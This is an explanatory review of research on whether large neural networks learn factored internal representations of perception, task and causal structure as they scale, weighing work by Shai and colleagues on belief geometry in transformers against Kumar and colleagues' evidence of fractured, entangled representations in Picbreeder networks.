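# Factored representations of perception, tasks and causal reasoning in large models: the evidence that they emerge with scale

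## What the claim says

A large neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, turns an input into an output by computing long lists of numbers in successive layers. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the settings that govern this computation, until the outputs are good. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers it computes, so any structure in them arises during training. Interpretability researchers try to work out that structure afterward.

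The claim is that as networks get larger, they come to represent independent aspects of a situation in separate parts of their internal activity. These aspects are what the input shows, what task the user has set, and what depends on what. If so, a researcher could inspect or correct one aspect without changing the others. This combines several claims that need different evidence and are more often made separately than together.

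### A red cube and two questions

Suppose a user gives a model a picture of a red cube resting on a wooden block. The user types "Name the colour of the cube", and then "What happens to the cube if someone takes the block away?" A competent model outputs "red" for the first prompt and some version of "it falls" for the second.

Models that accept pictures usually combine an image encoder, which converts the picture into lists of numbers, with a language model, which takes in those lists alongside the words. The language model is nearly always a transformer. It splits its input into small units called tokens and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. In a large model it may contain several thousand numbers, which makes it a point in a space with that many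 dimensions.

Those numbers must encode that the cube is red, since the model can output the right word. The usual guess about how they do so is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that it has become a standard way to measure and alter what language models encode. A subspace, such as a line or a plane, is a set of such directions. If colour has its own plane, changing the cube from red to blue means moving within that plane.

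The simplest way to check whether a model represents a property such as colour is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from many pictures whose colours are known and fits a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, that predicts "red" from the activation *h*. If the sum also works on new pictures, colour is readable at that layer, though the model may not use it. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested models on short simulated videos, some of which broke the laws of physics. No model averaged more than 54% at telling plausible videos from implausible ones on the main benchmark, where guessing gives 50% and people score about 80%. Yet probes on the image-encoder side (small neural networks, so not strictly linear) could pick up cues to plausibility in the same videos, which means the information was present but the language model made poor use of it.

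Activation patching gets at use. The researcher runs the model once on the red cube and once on a blue cube in an otherwise identical picture, then copies an activation from the blue run into the red run and lets the computation finish. If the output changes from "red" to "blue", the copied numbers matter for the answer. A finer version copies only the part that lies in the supposed colour subspace. With *P* as the projection onto that subspace, the patched activation is

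*h*_new = *h*_red − *P h*_red + *P h*_blue.

If colour has its own subspace, then with the patch in place the model should answer the first question with "blue" and still predict a fall when asked the second.

### Factored, joint and entangled

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest definitions. They concern uncertainty, so suppose the picture is blurred and the object could have any of three colours and any of three shapes. A joint representation stores a probability for each of the nine combinations, which takes eight independent numbers because the probabilities sum to one. A factored representation stores the colour probabilities in one subspace and the shape probabilities in another, orthogonal subspace, and needs only 2 + 2 = 4 numbers. In general, for parts with *d*₁, *d*₂, … possible states, the joint representation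 takes (*d*₁ × *d*₂ × …) − 1 dimensions and the factored one takes (*d*₁ − 1) + (*d*₂ − 1) + …. For ten attributes with three possible values each, the joint representation takes 59,048 dimensions and the factored one takes 20. A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions is too small for the joint representation.

The factored code makes this saving by losing the link between colour and shape, which the joint code keeps. Suppose the blur leaves two equally likely possibilities, a red cube or a blue ball. The factored code holds "half red, half blue" and "half cube, half ball", and multiplying those figures gives a red ball a 25% chance, though the picture rules it out. Similarly, when two objects are in view, one pool of colours and one pool of shapes cannot, without some further mechanism, distinguish a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball. *Testing the Limits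 of Fine-Tuning for Improving* (2025) discusses work by Campbell and colleagues, who suggest that vision-language models do badly on scenes with several objects for roughly this reason, because the objects share the same representational resources.

In an entangled representation, changing the code for one part also changes the code for another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of an image generator in which the neurons that alter a person's hair colour also alter the foliage in the background. Kumar and colleagues also use the word "factored", but they mean that independent capabilities do not interfere with each other, and they test for this by varying a network's weights. Shai and colleagues use the word to describe the geometry of activations, so a network could plausibly be factored in one sense but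 not the other.

A successful linear probe doesn't prove that a factor has its own subspace. In the joint code with its nine probabilities, the probability of red is the sum of the probabilities of a red cube, a red ball and the third red shape. A linear probe computes weighted sums, so it can read colour perfectly from this code even though the code isn't factored. Shai and colleagues recovered every factor by regression in their own experiments, but they still had to count the dimensions in use and measure how far the subspaces overlapped before they could conclude anything about factoring.

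In the joint code, the shift from "red cube" to "blue cube" points in a different direction from the shift from "red ball" to "blue ball", so an edit to the representation worked out on cubes doesn't work on balls. In a factored code the two shifts are the same, so the same edit works on both.

Another concern is that people may keep finding linear structure because it is the only kind they can recognise with their tools. The essay *DL models are secretly linear* (2023), which argued that networks are almost entirely linear inside, listed this as the way its own argument could fail.

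### Perception, task and causal logic

"Perception" here means the properties of the input that the network has encoded, such as that an object is red, is a cube or is resting on a block. "Task description" means the operation the prompt calls for, such as naming a colour or predicting an outcome. Experimenters can pair the same picture with different tasks. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) paired images with different questions on intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology, including one on how many blocks of a Jenga tower will fall. Sometimes a single activation, called a task vector, encodes the task, and a researcher can copy it into the model's run on another prompt to make the model perform the task there.

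"Causal logic" is the slippery term, because people use it for two different things.

A dependency graph is a directed graph without cycles that shows which steps of an argument depend on which others. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) builds these graphs for logic puzzles. Each premise, intermediate conclusion and final answer is a node, and arrows run from the premises of each inference to its conclusion. For the cube, "the cube rests only on the block" and "someone removes the block" lead to "nothing supports the cube". That statement and "unsupported objects fall" lead to "the cube falls".

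A causal model specifies what influences what in the world, so we can use it to work out what would follow from an intervention. Here the block influences the cube's position, and the cube's colour influences neither the block nor the position.

In this example the two sets of arrows match, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse. They point in opposite directions when someone finds the cube on the floor and concludes that the block is gone, because the argument runs from the cube to the block while the influence still runs from the block to the cube. A proof in algebra has a dependency graph but no causes. So when a probe recovers the graph of an argument from a model's activations, that is evidence about how the model encodes steps of reasoning, but not yet evidence that it encodes what would happen if someone moved the block.

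Perception and causal models also overlap in content. The variables in a causal model, such as the positions of objects, can be functions of the pixels in an image, as Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues point out in *Factored space models*. For example, "the block is under the cube" describes both what the picture shows and the value of a causal variable. Separation is therefore most sensibly read as meaning that the code for where things are can change while the code for how support relates to falling stays the same, and vice versa. This reading assumes that the relation appears in the activations. It may exist only in the parameters, in the way one layer turns "unsupported" into "falls", in which case there is no subspace to look for.

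### Three claims that can come apart

The compound claim contains three statements:

- Separation within a domain: factors of one kind have their own subspaces. An edit that turns the red cube blue leaves it a cube.
- Separation between domains: perception, task and causal structure have their own subspaces. Swapping "name the colour" for "predict what happens" leaves the codes for red and for cube as they were.
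- Growth with scale: one or both kinds of separation increase as models get bigger. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation spent on training, and a trend in one need not be a trend in another.

None of these claims implies the next. A network might store colour and shape in perfectly separate planes while its code for the task overlaps both. It might also separate visual information from task information but still encode colour and shape jointly. Either kind of separation could be complete in a small network and stay the same or weaken in a larger one.

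Most experiments test separation within a domain, because colour and shape are easy to vary. Separation between domains is harder to test, partly because it can hold only at some layers. The network's answer depends on both the picture and the task, so the network has to combine them at some layer. A claim about separation therefore has to specify the layer.

Differences in performance also do not show whether a network stores two abilities separately in its activations, since it can succeed at one and fail at the other either way. The largest open models that Ballout and colleagues tested named colours with 100% accuracy but judged physical plausibility barely better than chance, although one reached 97.7% on a type of scene about gravity and support, which is close to the cube's situation. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do much better.

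The statements have different practical consequences. If separation within a domain holds, a researcher can read or change a single attribute without understanding the whole network. It should also help with compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar factors correctly, such as a purple pyramid when the model was trained on purple things and pyramids but never on a purple pyramid. Separation between domains would matter more for correcting models. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that unsupported objects float. If it represents the relevant causal structure separately from colour and task, one repair could cover red cubes and blue balls, in descriptions and in plans. Otherwise, the developer may have to repair each context separately and check each time for damage elsewhere. The effect of scale on separation determines whether all this gets easier or harder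 as models get larger.

### Who holds something like it

No published paper appears to claim in full that factored representations of perception, tasks and causal reasoning emerge with scale in large models. Shai and colleagues come closest with their factored world hypothesis, which says that transformers tend to represent factors in separate low-dimensional subspaces, even where a higher-dimensional representation would be more accurate. Their evidence comes from small networks trained on synthetic data, and their factors are abstract processes that are not divided into perception, tasks and causal structure. In a footnote, they predict "extreme pressure to factor" in frontier models because a finite residual stream could not otherwise represent much of the world, but they did not measure this.

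Critics call a looser version of this claim representational optimism. Kumar and colleagues use the name for the hope that good internal representations develop by themselves as data and computation grow, a view they call "rarely stated outright". They argue against it because training can leave a network's knowledge fractured and entangled even when its outputs are perfect. However, Shai and colleagues cite them and say that the factoring results give reason for such optimism. "Good representations" is much vaguer than "separate subspaces for perception, task and causal structure", so somebody could easily accept the first and doubt the second.

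Other papers each address one part of the claim. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) presents proofs and experiments in which agents that optimally solve many classification tasks come to represent the underlying factors along nearly orthogonal directions. This is separation among factors, but it comes from having many tasks rather than a larger network. Contrary to the default assumption that scale just makes models more reliable, *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) argues that it reorganises how they represent reasoning, but such a reorganisation need not separate the factors.

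Many people expect the reverse. Transformers seem to pack more learned directions into their activations than there are dimensions, so the subspaces overlap, which is called superposition. According to *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, by Guide Labs, a company that works on interpretable models, the standard practice has been to reverse-engineer such networks and to expect the problem to get worse with scale.

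## Why training on prediction might produce factored representations

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token of a text. Shai and colleagues argue that this pushes a transformer towards a factored representation, even though the task makes no reference to colours, shapes or any other parts of the world. They start from what a perfect predictor would have to keep track of.

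### Hidden states and the predictive vector

Suppose the text is generated by a hidden Markov model. At each step, the model is in some internal state, and with fixed probabilities it emits a token and moves to another state. A reader sees only the tokens. This assumption rules out very little, because with enough states a hidden Markov model can produce essentially any distribution over sequences.

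One example from Shai and colleagues has two states. From state 1 the machine always emits a 1, then either stays or moves to state 2. From state 2 it either emits a 0 and returns to state 1, or emits a 1 and stays. Suppose each choice has probability 0.5, and the reader currently gives state 1 a probability of 0.7 and state 2 a probability of 0.3. The reader then sees a 1. The machine can be in state 1 only if it started there and stayed, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. It can be in state 2 after starting in either state, with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing both by their sum, 0.85, gives the new belief, about (0.41, 0.59).

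To do this in general, write one matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ for each token *x*. Its entry in row *s* and column *s′* is the probability that a machine in state *s* emits *x* and moves to *s′*. The reader multiplies the current belief by the matrix for the token that arrived and rescales. After the context *x*₁ … *x*ₗ the belief is

*η* = *η*₀ *T*⁽ˣ₁⁾ ⋯ *T*⁽ˣₗ⁾ / (*η*₀ *T*⁽ˣ₁⁾ ⋯ *T*⁽ˣₗ⁾ **1**),

where *η*₀ is the belief before any tokens and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator just adds up the entries. Shai and colleagues call *η* the predictive vector. Two contexts with the same predictive vector give every possible future the same probability, so the vector holds everything in the past that helps with prediction. For a machine with *d* states it varies in *d* − 1 dimensions, because its entries sum to one.

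Shai, Marzen and colleagues had already found in 2024 that transformers trained on such sequences represent these beliefs linearly in the residual stream, even when the set of possible beliefs forms a fractal. The newer paper covers the case where the hidden machine has parts.

### Two factors, worked through

Run two of the two-state machines side by side and merge their outputs into one token: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. Say the reader's belief is (0.7, 0.3) about the first machine and (0.6, 0.4) about the second. If the machines are independent, the belief about the four combined states comes from multiplying each entry of one by each entry of the other:

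(0.7, 0.3) ⊗ (0.6, 0.4) = (0.42, 0.28, 0.18, 0.12).

This operation is the tensor product. No information is lost in either direction, since 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.7 and 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.6. The joint representation stores the four-entry vector, which varies in three dimensions, and the factored one stores the two short vectors, which vary in one dimension each.

The next symbol is D, so both machines emitted a 1. The first belief becomes (0.41, 0.59), as before, and the same arithmetic changes the second to (0.375, 0.625). Updating the four-entry joint vector directly gives (0.154, 0.257, 0.221, 0.368), which is exactly the product of the two beliefs. A predictor can therefore update each belief separately throughout the text without forming the joint one.

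This works because the matrix for each token is itself a tensor product, with one piece for each machine:

*T*⁽ˣ⁾ = *T*₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ *T*₂⁽ˣ⁾.

Shai and colleagues call a generator with this property conditionally independent. The second machine's probabilities may still depend on the bit that the first has just emitted, because the token reveals that bit. Any pattern of such dependencies is allowed as long as it has no cycles.

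The belief (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) assigns probability 0.5 to both machines being in state 1 and 0.5 to both being in state 2. This is another case like the red cube and blue ball. The belief about each machine on its own is (0.5, 0.5), and multiplying those gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The factored code has lost one bit of information, the fact that the two states match.

All possible beliefs about four states fill a tetrahedron. The beliefs that are products form a curved surface inside it, on which the first entry times the fourth equals the second times the third. The first example lies on the surface (0.42 × 0.12 and 0.28 × 0.18 are both 0.0504), and the second lies off it (the two products are 0.25 and 0). Shai and colleagues prove that a linear map takes the surface into the factored code without loss, and that a belief on the surface stays there if the generators are conditionally independent.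 Away from the surface, many different joint beliefs map to the same factored one.

A belief can easily leave the surface of product beliefs. The beliefs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are both products, but if the reader can't tell which is right, their average is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), which is not a product. So an observation that leaves open which of two things happened will usually create correlations.

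The proof shows that a transformer can use a factored code, but a large enough transformer could predict just as well with the joint code. The factored world hypothesis adds that training has an inductive bias towards the factored code, meaning that it tends to produce this code even though the data would allow others. That claim needs to be tested by experiment.

### The experiment with five factors

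Shai and colleagues built a token generator from five hidden factors. Three are copies of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols. The other two are copies of Bloch Walk, which emits one of four symbols. No ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce Bloch Walk, but a generalised version with three-dimensional vectors can. At each step, the five symbols together determine one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, and a start marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The tokens are plain integers that don't show which five symbols produced them, so a network can discover the factors only from the statistics of which tokens follow which.

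The network was a GPT-2-style transformer with four layers and a residual stream of width 120, trained to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens. Each of the five factors has a three-entry predictive vector, so a joint representation would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one would vary in 5 × 2 = 10.

Linear regression recovered all five predictive vectors from the activations. As with the colour probe, this result is compatible with either code, so the next step was to count dimensions. Principal component analysis finds directions in order of how much the activations vary along them, and the count is the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance. The count was about 100 before training, dropped below 10 early in training, and then settled at 11.

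The gap between 11 and 242 dimensions slightly overstates the result. A joint code would put little variance into many of its 242 dimensions, so it should need only about 135 to reach the 95% threshold, while the factored code should still need 10. That difference is still clear. A more serious concern is that the main run's residual stream, at width 120, couldn't have held the joint code, so that run is a poor test of whether training favors the factored code. The runs at width 480 are a better test because they had room for all 242 dimensions, and the networks still settled near the factored count. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

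A low dimension count doesn't show that each factor has its own subspace. To find the subspaces, Shai and colleagues generated sequences that varied one factor's symbols while keeping the other four factors' symbols fixed, then ran principal component analysis on the activations. At the 95% threshold, the five factors needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when taken together. The two totals would have been equal if no two factors shared a direction, so the subspaces overlap slightly.

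Even matching figures wouldn't establish right angles, since two lines ten degrees apart span a plane just as well as two perpendicular ones do. For the angles there is a separate measure of overlap,

overlap(*A*, *B*) = Tr(*P*_A *P*_B) / *d*_min,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the projections onto the two subspaces, Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and *d*_min is the dimension of the smaller subspace. It is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Over training it fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, though only for the first two principal components of each factor. Those are the two in which the theory puts the belief. So "orthogonal subspaces" is a fair description of where most of the variance lies, and an approximate one.

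The separation begins before the first layer, in the table that turns each token into its starting vector. After training, this table varied in only about 12 directions, the number needed to code the five symbols separately (two for each factor with three possible symbols and three for each factor with four). The table had no such structure before training.

In a second version, the five factors formed a chain, and each factor's behaviour depended on the symbols from the factors above it. The activations again settled at 10 dimensions, and regression again recovered every factor. This result bears only indirectly on the causal part of the larger claim, because the subspaces hold the states of the factors, while the influence of one factor on the next would have to be in the network's parameters.

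Results were less consistent for recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. A plain recurrent network of width 32 needed about 10 dimensions, like the transformers, but one of width 64 needed about 16, so width affects the measurement even in models this small. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory, used more dimensions than the factored prediction even at width 32. Still, every recurrent network was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, including a plain network of width 256 that had room for the joint code. Transformers seem to tend more strongly toward factored representations, and Shai and colleagues leave the reason open.

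### A preference for factoring, or for few dimensions?

The main evidence for an inductive bias toward factoring comes from runs in which factoring makes predictions less accurate. Shai and colleagues replaced each token, with probability *ε*, by a different token chosen at random. There is no way to tell which tokens were replaced, so the correct belief after each token is an average over the possible original tokens. That average is no longer a product of separate beliefs about each factor. The team trained networks at eight values of *ε* between 0 and 0.5.

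At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They then gradually spread into more dimensions as the networks recovered the accuracy lost with the factored code. With *ε* at 0.05 or less, the final state hardly differed from the noiseless one. The spread was clear from 0.1 upwards, although even at 0.5 the distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

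Shai and colleagues call the factored solution an attractor, which networks find quickly and leave only under sustained pressure. They may be right, but a bias towards few dimensions would produce the same curves as a bias towards factoring. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, often picks up the few directions that reduce the error most and adds weaker ones later, and in this data the best ten-dimensional approximation is the factored one. Telling the two biases apart would require data on which an entangled code with equally few dimensions predicts as well as the factored code does. The results for the noisy runs also include only the number of dimensions the networks used, not the angles between the factors, so they are weaker evidence than the noiseless runs at width 480.

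The published versions also differ on whether they include the claim of a bias. Shai and colleagues make the claim in the abstract of their February 2026 preprint. In one abstract on the website of ICML 2026, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, they say only that models gradually expand their dimensionality when noise or dependencies break the independence. This milder version is closer to what the curves show, but it would be a mistake to read it as a retraction, because another listing on the same site keeps the preprint's wording.

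The output layer may partly explain why networks factor in the noiseless case. A transformer computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, which turns sums into products. If a token combines five symbols that are independent given the context, its probability is a product of five terms and its ideal score is a sum of five. A network that keeps the factors apart can just add the terms. Shai and colleagues point out that, in these generators, each factor's predictive vector corresponds one-to-one with the odds of that factor's next symbol. So the experiment can't distinguish a network that tracks hidden states from one that tracks five sets of next-symbol odds.

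In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), Ray, Riechers and Shai trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from two different Mess3 processes. Each sequence came entirely from one process, so the model had to infer which process was running as well as its state. Beliefs about both vary in five dimensions, but the next-token probabilities vary in only two. A linear map from the activations recovered the five-dimensional beliefs with an *R*² of about 0.985 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. Small transformers can evidently encode more about the future than predicting the next token requires.

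### What the order of tokens adds

A well-known theorem seems to rule out learning factored representations through prediction. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can recover independent factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about the data and the model. "Disentangled" is the older word for representations that keep factors apart. Given two or more independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new variable depends on every old one, yet the new variables have exactly the same distribution as the old. The scrambled factors could have produced the same data, so nothing in the data favours the originals.

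In the simplest case, two independent quantities, *a* and *b*, each follow the standard bell curve. The mixtures *u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2 are then also independent and follow the same curve. If *a* is the size of an object and *b* its brightness, photographs give no reason to prefer "size and brightness" over *u* and *v*.

The order of frames in a film can distinguish size and brightness from their mixtures, *u* and *v*, which the theorem shows is impossible with separate snapshots. Suppose that size drifts slowly from frame to frame while brightness flickers. Each can then be predicted from its own past alone, whereas both mixtures drift and flicker, and predicting *u* requires knowing *v*. The order wouldn't help if size and brightness changed in the same way and at the same rate, because the mixtures would then be as good as the originals.

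The theory of Shai and colleagues makes the corresponding assumption about the data, that the matrices for all tokens split into the same factors. Sequential data meets this assumption only if its generator is built that way. Shai and colleagues call it "quite special" for beliefs to stay on the product surface. A belief picked at random from the tetrahedron would almost certainly lie off that surface, and most ways of updating beliefs create correlations even where there were none.

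The theory also needs two assumptions about the network. Ray and colleagues say that their predicted geometry follows if the network updates its representation linearly, apart from rescaling, and reads probabilities off that representation linearly. Under slightly weaker assumptions, other codes can hold the same information in the same number of dimensions. Ray and colleagues also found that the geometry appears most cleanly when the experimenter chooses to start training from small weights.

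These assumptions also don't force the factors' planes to be at right angles. If two planes in a perfectly factored code are tilted towards each other but still share no direction, a later layer can undo the tilt and the predictions stay the same. The theory therefore makes the low overlap in the five-factor experiment plausible but doesn't imply it; the low overlap is an empirical finding about training. It is also the more useful part of the result for editing one factor without changing another.

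### Many tasks in place of many tokens

A second theoretical route to separated factors gets around the theorem of Locatello and colleagues by supplying labels. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, which cites that theorem's paper as a contrarian view, considers a world with *D* hidden quantities. An agent receives a stream of noisy measurements of these quantities, scrambled by an unknown function that keeps distinct inputs distinct, and must answer many yes-or-no questions at once. Each answer depends on which side of a straight boundary the point defined by the true quantities lies. When *D* = 2, the boundaries are lines across a plane.

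The argument goes through distances. An agent that gives the correct probabilities is close to 50% for points near a boundary and close to 0% or 100% for points far away, so each probability reveals how far the agent's best estimate lies from that boundary. Distances to enough boundaries fix a position, much as distances to a few landmarks fix a place on a map. With unit-length boundary normals as the rows of a matrix *C*, the offsets of the boundaries in *b*, noise of size *σ*, *t* measurements and the answers *Ŷ*, the estimate is

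*μ* = (*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹ *C*ᵀ ( (*σ*/√*t*) Φ⁻¹(*Ŷ*) + *b* ),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a distance using the bell curve. The agent computes its answers from its internal state, so that state must contain *μ*.

This requires at least *D* boundaries that together span every direction. It also requires noise, because without it every answer would be only yes or no, and the distances would disappear. If the network's output function is S-shaped, as is common, then *μ* is also linearly readable from the state, to a close approximation. A suboptimal agent still comes close, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks, provided its mistakes are independent and average to zero.

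So far, we can conclude only that the hidden quantities can be read from the agent's state. In the linear approximation, each quantity's direction in that state is a column of *C*, with one entry per task. These columns are nearly perpendicular to one another when there are many more tasks than hidden quantities and the task boundaries are random. If most tasks happened to weigh the same two quantities together, their columns would point in more similar directions. How well the agent separates the quantities therefore depends on the mix of tasks it was trained on.

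The theorem also does not show that a representation singles out the factors people have names for. A representation that places size and brightness at right angles, on the same scale, also places the two mixtures *u* and *v* at right angles. Because it preserves the whole plane faithfully, a researcher could change size while leaving brightness alone, but would still need to know which direction is size.

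Experiments in small networks support the theory. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* trained recurrent networks on two hidden quantities, then fitted a linear decoder on three quadrants of the plane those quantities define. The decoder reached a median *r*² of 0.96 on the unseen fourth quadrant, against 0.97 for a decoder fitted on all four. This is a stricter test than an ordinary probe, because a decoder that exploits quirks of the region it was fitted on should fail in a new one. GPT-2-style transformers represented the quantities in perpendicular directions with only as many tasks as quantities, whereas the recurrent networks needed more tasks.

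The theory may apply to language models, since predicting text can be thought of as doing many tasks at once and, according to the paper, the theory requires only competence at many tasks, however the system acquired it. But the paper's experiments train on labelled questions about the hidden quantities, with boundaries chosen at random. The tasks implicit in web text aren't chosen at random, so the step from the quantities being readable to their being represented in perpendicular directions seems least safe.

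### From five factors to a large model

These small networks were trained on synthetic data whose factors are either exactly independent or dependent by a known amount. In real data, factors are mostly only partly independent. Bananas tend to be yellow, for example, so a model that stores colour and shape with no link between them predicts worse than one that keeps the link. We can't tell from the noise experiments how much worse it predicts, or how much training a large model needs before it uses the extra dimensions needed to represent the link.

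Shai and colleagues expect frontier models to learn factored representations because the residual stream is too small for a joint code, though they haven't tested this. The lack of space is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that models will factor, because space for perpendicular subspaces is limited too. A residual stream with 4,000 dimensions has space for 2,000 perpendicular planes, and the world surely has more than 2,000 things that vary. A model could stay within the available space by letting subspaces overlap, dropping rare distinctions or storing some small groups of factors jointly.

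Ray and colleagues offer a possible solution based on the fact that real training data comes from many sources, such as forum posts and instruction manuals, while any one text comes from only one or a few. In their theory, each source gets its own subspace, which grows or shrinks with the probability that the source is active. They found this in their experiment with two Mess3 processes. If most subspaces are near zero most of the time, many can share a space without much interference. But this is not quite a factored representation, because the probabilities of the sources sum to one, so raising one lowers the rest. Ray and colleagues also predict that a network trained on sources that themselves have parts would separate those parts, but the experiment they report doesn't test this.

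There has been one search for such beliefs in a language model of realistic size. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, Google's nine-billion-parameter model. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped 16,384 such directions into clusters and looked for clusters whose activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shapes that beliefs about three or four hidden states would make.

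Thirteen clusters qualified. The main test was whether a point's position within the shape predicts the next token better than the best single direction does, as it should if the position really is a mixture of states. Five clusters passed on at least one of two samples, and two of them passed on both. According to the reported values, none of the three control clusters, which were built from random groupings, passed, although a caption says that one did. When Levinson tried to steer the model's output by moving activations within the shapes, the random clusters did about as well as most of the real ones. The cluster with the best score, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person, scored 0.419, compared with 0.358 for the best control.

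Levinson reasonably calls the evidence preliminary. It also concerns an earlier step than factoring, since a triangle suggests that the model encodes a belief about one hidden variable but does not show whether the beliefs about two variables lie at right angles. Even if a large model had a factored structure, it might be hard to find with the available tools. On a small transformer trained on five-part synthetic data much like that of Shai and colleagues, Levinson's method found all five factors without being told about them, but with a mean *R*² of only 0.61.

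These belief-geometry experiments also come from a small group of connected researchers. The two papers by Shai and colleagues and the one by Ray and colleagues share authors, several of them at the research group Simplex, which also gave Levinson a scholarship and computing resources. This is normal for a young line of research, but it means that most of the results rely on the same few generators and the same theoretical framework. Kumar and colleagues studied other networks and found fractured structure instead. Their networks were small and trained by gradient descent to reproduce pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked.

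## The case that trained networks stay fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that networks trained by gradient descent towards a fixed objective tend to have badly organised internal representations. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis and base their case against representational optimism on it.

A fractured representation splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and has no entanglement, so independent behaviours don't disturb each other.

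*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the function *y* = |*x*| as an example. A network can compute it as *k* · (max(*x*, 0) + max(−*x*, 0)) with *k* = 1. Changing *k* changes the slope on both sides, so the function stays symmetric. Another network might produce the same outputs by computing *a* · max(*x*, 0) + *b* · max(−*x*, 0) with *a* = *b* = 1. This representation is fractured because it stores the slope twice, so changing *a* alone breaks the symmetry. In an entangled representation, changing the weight for the slope would also move the corner.

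The second network is fractured but not entangled, because its two slopes never interfere. Only entanglement directly contradicts the claim that large models factor, but fracture would make factoring much less useful. For example, a model could represent colour separately from shape in a hundred contexts but use a different code for colour in each, so an edit worked out in one context would fail in another.

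### One picture, two networks

Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of networks with nearly identical outputs but very different histories. One of each pair came from Picbreeder, where every picture is the output of its own small network. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows everything the network does. Each hidden neuron can also be drawn as a picture by colouring every pixel according to how active the neuron is there.

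Visitors to Picbreeder looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The site then made small random changes to the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons, and showed the offspring. The process had no target picture. Kumar and colleagues took three of the results: a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

To make the other network of each pair, they rewrote the evolved network in standard layers that perform exactly the same computation. (On the skull's original irregular wiring, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts.) They then replaced the weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The copies look the same as the originals. Some setting of the trained network's weights reproduces the evolved network exactly, but gradient descent found a different solution.

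The main test was a weight sweep, which varies a single weight up and down and redraws the picture at each value.

- In the evolved skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Sweeping one weight opens the mouth, and sweeping another closes one eye. In the trained copy, the two halves don't match until the output layer, and sweeps distort the skull in ways that correspond to nothing recognisable.
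- Sweeps of the evolved butterfly change it while keeping its wings symmetrical. The trained copy encodes the two wings separately, and sweeps often break the symmetry.
- The evolved apple has separate neurons for background, body and stem, and one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained copy, a weight that changes the apple's size changes the stem too, and another changes the stem's colour along with the background.

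The butterfly is the clearest example of fracture, and the apple is the clearest example of entanglement. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, aiming to show both kinds of network at their best, but they also released all the sweeps.

Kumar and colleagues redrew the skull copy's layers along their principal components, in case the trained network was well organised along directions that combine several neurons. The patterns looked only slightly tidier. They also swept the weights along random directions, and the contrast between evolved and trained networks remained. This second control tests whether changes stay coherent. It is weaker evidence about factoring than it sounds, because a random direction would cut across several factors even in a perfectly factored network. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure how far the subspaces for different factors overlap, as Shai and colleagues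 did for their five-factor transformer.

### How much the skull can show

Picbreeder selected for almost exactly what the sweeps measure. Each new generation came from random changes to a parent's weights, and visitors kept breeding from pictures whose offspring looked interesting. A network in which changing a weight produces a recognisable new skull would do well under this selection, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that Picbreeder favours such networks. The three pictures are also among the best of thousands. The evolved networks therefore prove that much tidier solutions exist, but they are a demanding standard for an ordinary training method, which does not reward a network for producing interesting pictures when its weights change.

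The network was also trained to produce only one picture, and a single picture of a skull doesn't show that the mouth can open while the eyes stay the same. In Shai and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the five factors varied across the training sequences. Their theory gives little reason to expect a network trained on one picture to learn a factored representation, so the two results are compatible.

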